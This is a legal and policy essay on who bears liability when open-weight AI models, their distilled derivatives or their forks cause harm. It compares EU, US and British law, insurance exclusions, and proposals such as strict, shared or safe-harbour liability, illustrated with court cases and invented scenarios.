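Causation is a greater obstacle for someone suing the sponsor of an open-weight model. The law requires a proximate cause, which is one connected closely enough to the injury that it is fair to hold the defendant responsible. Nobel and colleagues explain that a sponsor can point to the people who modified and used the model after it gave up control. It can also argue that nobody can put permanent safeguards into something designed for others to change. If a model has passed through many hands, the injured person may be unable to show whose version caused the harm. If the loss is purely financial, the economic loss doctrine generally blocks the claim.

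Nobel and colleagues conclude that releasing weights, the least reversible kind of openness, may carry the least legal risk. Publishing safety tests and operating records can increase the risk, because a claimant can use them as evidence of carelessness. However, the low risk of releasing weights depends on defences that a court might not accept. Other people's misconduct does not always excuse a defendant who should have foreseen it, and the more worst-case tests a sponsor runs, the harder it is to call misuse unforeseeable.

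In at least some cases, most states also hold commercial sellers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. Claims about software usually concern a defective design or a missing warning. It was long unclear whether software was a product, and courts are still working this out.

Nobel and colleagues cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit a mother brought after her teenage son, who used the company's chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the lawsuit to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. Character Technologies ran the chatbots itself and could change them for everyone, so the case offers little guidance on the liability of a sponsor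 that has given its weights away.

A verdict against Tesla is a more useful guide to liability for driving software. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in which a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a parked vehicle and killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing nearby. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, which had to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

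Benavides' family could therefore recover damages from the maker of a Level 2 system even though the driver was clearly at fault. A court could apply the same reasoning to comma.ai, but Tesla had built both the car and the software and could update them. In a case about openpilot, comma.ai could blame the carmaker's brakes or a fork's developers as well as the driver.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and argue that other people were at fault.

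The best-known court rulings on sponsors of open-weight models concern intellectual property. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled for Meta in a lawsuit by authors whose books it had used to train Llama. In November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected Getty Images' claims against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion but found some trademark infringement. Neither case involved an injury, and the only AI injury case in Nobel and colleagues' discussion of liability concerns a hosted chatbot. It appears unsettled whether a sponsor must compensate someone hurt by a downloaded copy.

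### Britain's insurer-first rule for self-driving cars

Northern Ireland also has to implement the new EU directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes. Great Britain still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the old directive. The Act covers a car and the software inside it, but it is unclear whether it covers software downloaded separately. A person suing the sponsor of a model might therefore have to prove negligence.

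The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 sets a separate rule for crashes involving self-driving cars. If an insured car causes an accident while lawfully driving itself, its insurer has to compensate the injured person, who does not have to work out which company or which part of the software was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the carmaker.

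This rule applies only to vehicles that the government recognises as capable of driving themselves, so it does not cover openpilot, which needs an attentive driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation system. A company must take responsibility for how each self-driving vehicle drives itself, and a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for that driving. The government plans to bring the system fully into force in 2027.

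### One crash, three legal systems

Suppose a sponsor publishes a large driving model free of charge under OpenMDW-1.1. A small company, the distiller, uses it to train a student model and sells the student to a parts supplier. The supplier puts the student in a driving computer, a carmaker installs the computer in a driverless taxi, and an operator buys and runs the taxi.

One night in 2028, the taxi hits a cyclist towing a luggage trailer. The sponsor's model often failed to recognise trailers in the dark, and the student model learned the same fault. Nobody in the chain tested for it. The cyclist's losses come to 1 million in the local currency.

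In the EU, the cyclist would probably sue the carmaker first. heise online's *Update for liability law* explains that under the German government's draft, product liability applies directly when faulty software in an autonomous vehicle causes an accident. The carmaker cannot avoid paying by blaming the distiller, because it is liable for the components it chose to include. It would also struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the fault, since a test with a trailer at night would have revealed it.

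The supplier and the distiller are liable too if their components were defective. The distiller made and sold the student model, so it cannot escape liability on the grounds that it copied the fault from a free model.

The sponsor has a stronger defense, because a component has to be part of the product or connected to it, and a distilled student need not contain any of its teacher's weights. The cyclist would have to argue that a teacher is a component of every model distilled from it, which stretches the definition. If the distiller had instead compressed the sponsor's weights and sold the result, part of the sponsor's model would be in the car. The court would then have to decide whether the sponsor had released the model commercially.

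The operator's liability depends on national traffic law. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle is liable for injuries without proof of fault, so the cyclist could also claim from the operator's motor insurer.

The cyclist can recover the full amount from any one of the liable companies. Suppose the carmaker pays 1 million, and a court later assigns it 50% of the responsibility, the supplier 20% and the distiller 30%. The carmaker can try to recover 200,000 from the supplier and 300,000 from the distiller. If the distiller is bankrupt, the other companies have to cover its 300,000, and the cyclist still keeps the full amount. The supplier may also have agreed not to seek money from the distiller, since the directive lets small software companies negotiate such waivers with the manufacturers that use their software.

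In the United States, the cyclist would probably sue the operator for negligence and the carmaker for a defective design. The supplier and distiller could be liable for a defective component. The cyclist could try to sue the sponsor for negligence, but would have to overcome the causation arguments that Nobel and colleagues describe. If a company goes bankrupt, the outcome depends on the state. Florida has largely abolished joint liability, so with the same division of responsibility, the cyclist would lose the distiller's 300,000.

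In Great Britain, if the taxi is an authorised self-driving vehicle, the operator's insurer pays the cyclist in full and then claims against the others. The insurer bears the loss if the distiller cannot pay.

| | EU | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest claim for the cyclist | Against the carmaker, or the operator where national law allows | Against the operator or carmaker | Against the operator's insurer |
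| Distiller | Liable if the student is a defective component | May be liable for negligence or a defective component | May be liable, though the 1987 Act may not cover the student by itself |
| Sponsor | Probably not liable for a distilled model | Liable only if careless and closely enough connected to the crash | Probably liable only for negligence |
| Who bears a bankrupt company's share | The other liable companies | The others or the cyclist, depending on the state | The insurer |

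If the cyclist had been riding without lights, a court in any of the three places could reduce the compensation. If the operator had ignored an update that fixed the fault, the EU carmaker would still owe the cyclist the full amount, because the car was defective when it was sold and a third party's failure does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The carmaker could then try to recover some of the money from the operator.

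A person injured in the EU would have fewer companies to sue if a fork caused the crash. When a car owner installs a volunteer's fork of openpilot on a comma.ai device, the carmaker has not approved the addition, and the exemption for free software probably protects the volunteer. The owner does not count as the modified car's manufacturer without putting it on the market. That leaves the driver, the driver's insurer and perhaps comma.ai, which sells the device commercially. comma.ai could argue that the defect was in the fork, and that allowing owners to install other people's software does not amount to consenting to a particular fork.

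### What insurers exclude

Companies in the chain usually rely on insurance to pay large claims, but their policies may not cover harm caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for management and professional liability policies that applies to almost any use, development or deployment of AI.

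A chatbot is clearly generative AI, but insurers and customers could disagree about whether these exclusions apply to a student model that turns camera images into steering commands. Because each insurer can decide whether to use an exclusion, two companies in the same supply chain may have different cover for the same accident.

The new EU directive may also leave gaps in older insurance policies. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release for German insurance brokers, urges them to check businesses' existing cover. Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies' exclusions and whether they cover software, lost data and psychological injury.

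Motor insurers have less freedom because the law requires cover for people a driver injures. For self-driving cars in Great Britain, an insurer may refuse to compensate a policyholder who made forbidden software changes or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. It must still pay other victims, but can then recover the full amount from the policyholder.

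## Should liability follow control?

Existing law does not settle who should pay when someone modifies an open-weight model and causes harm with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the question as unclear, and Tse and colleagues leave it open in their framework. A popular answer is that liability should follow control. Applied to open models, the argument runs:

1. Those who could have prevented a harm at reasonable cost should answer for it.
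2. After release, deployers and modifiers can prevent harms that the sponsor cannot.
3. So deployers and modifiers, and not the sponsor, should answer for those harms.

### The argument in its defenders' terms

Buytaert starts from experience with Drupal, the open source web software. Anyone can build a site with it, and an owner who uses a site for fraud is responsible because the owner decides what the site does. The Drupal project is responsible for its own decisions, such as keeping a privately reported security flaw quiet until a fix is ready, so that site owners have a fair chance to protect themselves.

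The same reasoning applies to AI agents. A model may write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the people who built the agent gave it permission. They can also require a person's approval, keep a log and make deletions reversible. The model's sponsor can do none of this inside someone else's product, so holding the builder liable gives an incentive to the party that can add these safeguards.

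AI Frontiers adds that making developers liable for other people's misuse would unfairly penalise companies for publishing their weights, because they could no longer watch for abuse or close accounts. Many of the best protections also lie outside AI, such as banks blocking suspicious payments or suppliers controlling the ingredients of weapons.

Some people in the industry would exempt sponsors from liability entirely. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2024 that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying models. Buytaert, by contrast, holds model developers responsible for training, testing and the decision to release, and accepts that several parties can be responsible for the same incident. Step 3 of the argument is therefore stronger than the principle people usually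 cite for it.

### Losing control is a choice

The second premise is mostly true. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that developers can monitor how a hosted model is used and update its safeguards, but lose such powers over downloaded copies.

But the sponsor had those powers until it chose to give them up by publishing the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that because release is irreversible, what a developer does beforehand matters more. If a sponsor could have found a flaw with a week of testing, it had a chance to prevent the harm at reasonable cost, so under the first premise it should be liable for it.

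The conclusion follows only if one also assumes that the last person able to prevent a harm is the only one who should pay. Few people would accept this in other settings. Buytaert's own examples include a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar has no control over the customer once he leaves, and he had the last chance to prevent the harm. Many American states nevertheless allow the victim to sue the bar.

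Sometimes the deployer has no real chance to prevent the harm either. Nobel and colleagues consider giving commercial users a "duty to inquire", which would require them to read model cards and known-vulnerability notices in proportion to the risk of what they are building. They also acknowledge that this duty has a limit. For example, a hospital cannot inspect training data that the sponsor keeps secret, so it may be unable to find a fault that the sponsor could have found easily.

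### What a sponsor can foresee

Sponsors know a good deal in advance about how strangers might misuse their models, so such misuse is a weaker case for excusing them from liability than it first appears. Major developers already describe the kinds of attacker they worry about, according to the threat-profiling paper. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models from which people have deliberately removed the safeguards. A sponsor that publishes a capable model today has good reason to expect that someone will do the same to it.

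A criminal's involvement does not always excuse the person who made the crime possible. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 ruling in which Florida's highest court held that an organisation storing anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. The organisation needed to be careful because the anthrax might be stolen.

A developer can foresee misuse without being careless. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer, like any programming teacher, could have predicted that some students would turn to crime, but it would be odd to make the developer pay for the theft. The sponsor should be liable only if the danger was serious enough, compared with the benefits, to make publishing the model unreasonable.

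A sponsor can also argue that the attacker would have used another model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed comparably. If the attacker could have used any of these models, it is hard to show that the harm depended on one release. But if every sponsor can use this defense, none will be held liable. A court could avoid that result by asking whether the release was careless at the time, and treating the availability of substitutes as one factor.

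If liability follows control, it can also fall on people from whom victims cannot collect. The person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous, and the attacker may be abroad or in prison. Victims who can seek compensation only from such downstream actors will often get nothing. This does not prove that the sponsor should pay instead, since being able to pay does not put it at fault, but defenders of the rule need to justify leaving those victims uncompensated.

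### The reward for giving up control

If keeping control makes a sponsor liable, the sponsor can save money by giving up its means of preventing harm. Suppose a sponsor requires people to register before they download a model, so that it can warn them about faults. The register costs almost nothing to run and reduces the expected harm from $10 million to $6 million. If the sponsor is liable only while it can reach its users, keeping the register exposes it to $6 million in claims. Deleting the register reduces that exposure to zero but adds $4 million to the expected harm to others.

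Releasing a model's weights, the riskier kind of release, can also lead to fewer successful claims because harm is harder to trace. Ramakrishnan compares a cyberattack through a company's API, which may leave a log, with one that uses downloaded weights. Victims of the second attack may never be able to show which model the attacker used. This problem exists whether or not the law requires proof of carelessness. Where it does, however, developers have to consider that a jury may hold the choice of a riskier release against them.

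A recent proposal could strengthen the incentive. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) would make a developer that stays closed accountable for every reported effect of its model unless the developer can show the model was not responsible. Developers that register their training and operating practices with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognised standard. The aim is to draw companies into oversight, but without a matching rule for open models, a company could escape the heavier burden by publishing its weights.

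There seems to be no documented case of a sponsor publishing weights or dropping a safety power to avoid liability, so the reason to worry is theoretical so far. NVIDIA said it moved to a licence without a guardrail clause for the sake of simplicity. Several leading companies keep their best models closed, even though the injury lawsuits so far have mostly concerned hosted chatbots. This suggests that the income from a closed model outweighs the legal risk.

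There is better support for a related worry, that companies avoid learning about dangers. Ramakrishnan cites legal research on toxic substances that explains why a manufacturer may rationally decide not to test a product when the results could help a claimant. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues the reverse, finding in case studies of nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that transparency lowers responsible developers' exposure to liability. Good records probably help a careful company in court, but a company deciding whether to run a test does not yet know what the record will show.

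Courts could remove much of the reward by judging sponsors on the control they could reasonably have kept. In the example above, deleting a nearly free register that prevented $4 million of harm would itself be careless. The same test is harder to apply to the weights, because a sponsor can keep full control of them only by not publishing them. A court would have to weigh the benefits of openness against the risk.

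### Making sponsors strictly liable

Under strict liability, a sponsor would pay for harm its model caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The law already treats a few unusually dangerous activities this way. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way.

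Making liability follow control is attractive because a sponsor could no longer leave the risks of its products to others. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, if advanced AI creates more value than harm, building it should still be profitable after the developer has paid for the harm. Weil also argues, in a paper that Ramakrishnan discusses, that negligence law fails when a model behaves dangerously in a way that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees because a court can find that releasing the model at all was careless, as a Pennsylvania court accepted in 2014 for drugs too harmful for anyone to use.

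Ramakrishnan mainly objects that a sponsor would have to pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. This seems especially serious for open models, since a sponsor that gives its weights away may earn nothing from the clinics and schools that use them. Weil answers in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that governments should subsidise the beneficial work directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from removing useful abilities that might lead to liability claims, such as writing code with both good and bad uses.

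Strict liability also works badly for the largest disasters. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can choose between a model release with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Either accident would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no financial reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule does, because a developer that took more care might owe nothing.

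### Sharing liability according to fault

A second approach accepts the first premise of the control argument but not its conclusion. Everyone who carelessly missed a chance to prevent the harm would pay a share of the damages, including the sponsor if it was careless in testing the model or deciding to release it. This suits open models, which reach people through several parties, and it gives each party a reason to take care.

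Making liability follow control would not excuse a sponsor for being generous. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under the common law, charitable motives did not excuse donors, and legislatures later gave them only limited protection. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) likens special treatment for open-source AI to charitable immunity, a discredited theory that shielded charities from lawsuits.

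The main difficulty is dividing the damages between the sponsor and whoever modified the model. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, identifies fragmented liability as one of the characteristic risks when outsiders retrain a model. If a court assigns 20% of the loss to the sponsor and 80% to a modifier nobody can find, either the victim goes without most of the money or the sponsor pays five times its share. Making the sponsor pay in full is easier to defend when the modifier's misuse was the danger that made the release careless, as with the stolen anthrax.

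Shared liability could also deter small projects. Nobel and colleagues note that community developers usually lack the money or insurance to survive a lawsuit, so a badly designed rule could leave only the largest companies in the field. They suggest that courts could instead hold hosts liable when they could have foreseen and prevented the misuse, but warn that this might discourage companies from offering essential services.

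### Protecting sponsors that meet a standard

Sponsors would prefer to know before a release what they must do to avoid liability. A law could set release standards and protect any sponsor that met them, though the value of that protection would depend almost entirely on the standards. Such a law could reward testing and disclosure. Nobel and colleagues favour safe harbours, or limited legal protections, for the transparency outsiders need to check a model.

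An Illinois bill would set a low standard for developers. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Fortune (2026) reports that these harms are death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that published both documents but carelessly skipped a cheap test could therefore be liable for seriously injuring one person but not for seriously injuring 100.

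OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, and its head of state and local government relations called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill was still in committee in late March 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that Illinois legislators passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires independent audits of large frontier developers. An outside audit would be a much better condition for legal protection than a document the company writes about itself.

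The White House proposed a broader shield in its policy framework of March 20, which recommends that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). In *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the law firm Jenner & Block compares this with the laws that protect gun manufacturers. A sponsor could benefit from such a shield without doing any testing.

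### Insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance or a common fund could pay victims even when the person at fault is anonymous or bankrupt. The United States has a fund for people injured by certain vaccines, and it protects the manufacturers from many lawsuits. According to research that Ramakrishnan cites, that protection revived vaccine research and partly stabilised prices. An insurer can also charge careless customers more, which preserves some of the incentive for caution that a simple payment scheme would remove.

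This works only if someone is willing to insure the risk. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, has warned that AI companies might find liability insurance impossible to get, and that only the richest could cover their own losses. If the law made insurance compulsory, smaller sponsors might have to stop publishing. A public fund avoids that problem, but it is unclear who should contribute when the model is free. Ramakrishnan also sees no obvious reason to compensate people injured by AI but not people with the same injuries from other causes. He considers such a government scheme too radical a change to make through liability law alone.

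### Three cases

Three invented cases show how much the choice of rule matters.

- **An unpatched flaw.** A sponsor misses an error in a medical model that ordinary testing would have found. It later publishes corrected weights and warns users, but a clinic ignores the warning for eight months and a patient gets the wrong dose.
- **Deliberate misuse.** An anonymous user removes a model's safeguards and uploads the result. A criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers.
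- **A fork without a limit.** Volunteers publish a fork of some driving software without its cap on steering force. A driver installs it, and the car swerves into a cyclist.

| Rule | Unpatched flaw | Deliberate misuse | Fork without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those in control after release pay | The clinic | The criminal and the modifier, if anyone can find them | The volunteers and the driver |
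| Strict liability for sponsors | The sponsor, which may recover some of the money from the clinic | The sponsor, however careful it was | The sponsor, although it supplied the limit |
| Shared liability according to fault | The clinic and the sponsor | The criminal and the modifier, plus the sponsor if the release was careless | The volunteers and the driver, plus the sponsor if it carelessly made the change easy |
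| Protection for meeting a standard | The clinic, plus the sponsor if the standard required the missed test | The criminal and the modifier, but not a sponsor that met the standard | The volunteers and the driver, but not a sponsor that met the standard |
| Compulsory insurance or a fund | The clinic's insurer | The fund | The driver's insurer |

Shared liability is most sensible for the unpatched flaw. The clinic could have installed the fix, so it should probably pay the larger part. But the sponsor created the danger by missing a test, and a later patch does not undo that. A rule based only on control after release would let the sponsor publish first and test afterwards at the clinic's expense.

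The fork best supports the argument that liability should follow control, because the sponsor included a limit, other people removed it, and the driver chose their version. Making the sponsor pay anyway would give it little credit for having included the limit. The sponsor should be liable, however, if it also sells the device and could have blocked software that failed its safety tests at little expense, because it had a practical way to prevent the harm and did not use it. In either case, the driver's insurer is the best source of prompt payment, since the cyclist should not have to trace a group of volunteers.

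No liability rule deals well with deliberate misuse. Gomes observes that liability gives commercial companies an incentive to be careful but does not address non-commercial misuse. Shared liability can at least hold a sponsor responsible if it never tested its model with the safeguards removed, and a fund can pay for the hospital's losses. But if the attack instead killed thousands of people, no company or fund could make up for it afterwards. Ramakrishnan therefore argues that lawsuits need to be combined with pre-release regulation that gives officials or independent experts the power to ensure that developers look for such dangers and reduce them.
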